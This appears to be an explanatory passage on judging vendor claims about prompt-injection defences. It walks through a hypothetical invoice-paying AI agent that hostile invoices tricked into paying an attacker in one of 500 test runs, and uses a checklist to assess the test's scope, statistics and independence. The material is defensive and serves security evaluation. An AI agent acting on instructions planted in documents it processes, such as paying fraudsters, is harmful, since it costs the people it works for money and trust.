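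The public version of a test report can safely include the claim, the product version, the attackers' budget and knowledge, the number of scenarios and runs, and the false alarm rate. The text of successful attacks can stay private, at least until the vendor fixes the weakness. Results for each layer may have to stay private for longer. If so, the auditor should state publicly whether each layer contributed anything. Readers must then take some of the evidence on trust, so they need to know who holds the full report and whether the vendor could have blocked publication.

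### A checklist for a vendor's claim

A hypothetical company sells an agent that pays suppliers' invoices. On its website, the company says the agent "blocks 99.8% of prompt injection attacks, independently tested". It had paid an outside firm to run the test. The firm wrote 50 hostile invoices in advance and ran each one ten times in May. The agent paid the attacker in one of the 500 runs.

| Question | What the test report contains | Judgment |
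|---|---|---|
| Could the claim be false? | Results for payments triggered by hostile invoices | The advertised claim is too broad, because the test covered no emails, web pages or data theft |
| Who is the attacker? | Someone who can send an invoice | Incomplete without the attacker's budget and knowledge |
| Was it the product customers use? | The May version, with default settings | Yes, for customers who kept those settings in May |
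| Did the attackers adapt? | Nobody changed an invoice after it failed | No evidence about a determined fraudster |
| How much do the numbers prove? | One success in 500 runs of 50 invoices | The true rate per run could be 0.9% if all runs were independent, and up to 9.1% of such invoices might work at least once in ten tries |
| What does each layer add? | Results for the whole stack only | The filter may have done nothing |
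| What does the protection cost in use? | No honest invoices in the test | The agent may hold up many legitimate payments |
| Who checked the results? | Software read the payment records, and a person reviewed a sample | Good |
| Is the result current? | The vendor loosened the filter in August after complaints | It no longer describes the product |
| Could the tester publish a bad result? | The contract allowed it, whatever the outcome | Good, although the vendor paid |

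The evidence shows only that the May version, with default settings, paid the attacker in one of 500 runs using 50 invoices written in advance. Before letting the agent pay suppliers unattended, a buyer should ask for a test of the current version by people who can practice on their own copy and revise each malicious invoice that fails. The testers should repeat the test with the filter off, and separately run about 1,000 legitimate invoices to count false alarms. Until those results arrive, the buyer can require a person to confirm any payment to a new bank account by calling the supplier on a number already on file.
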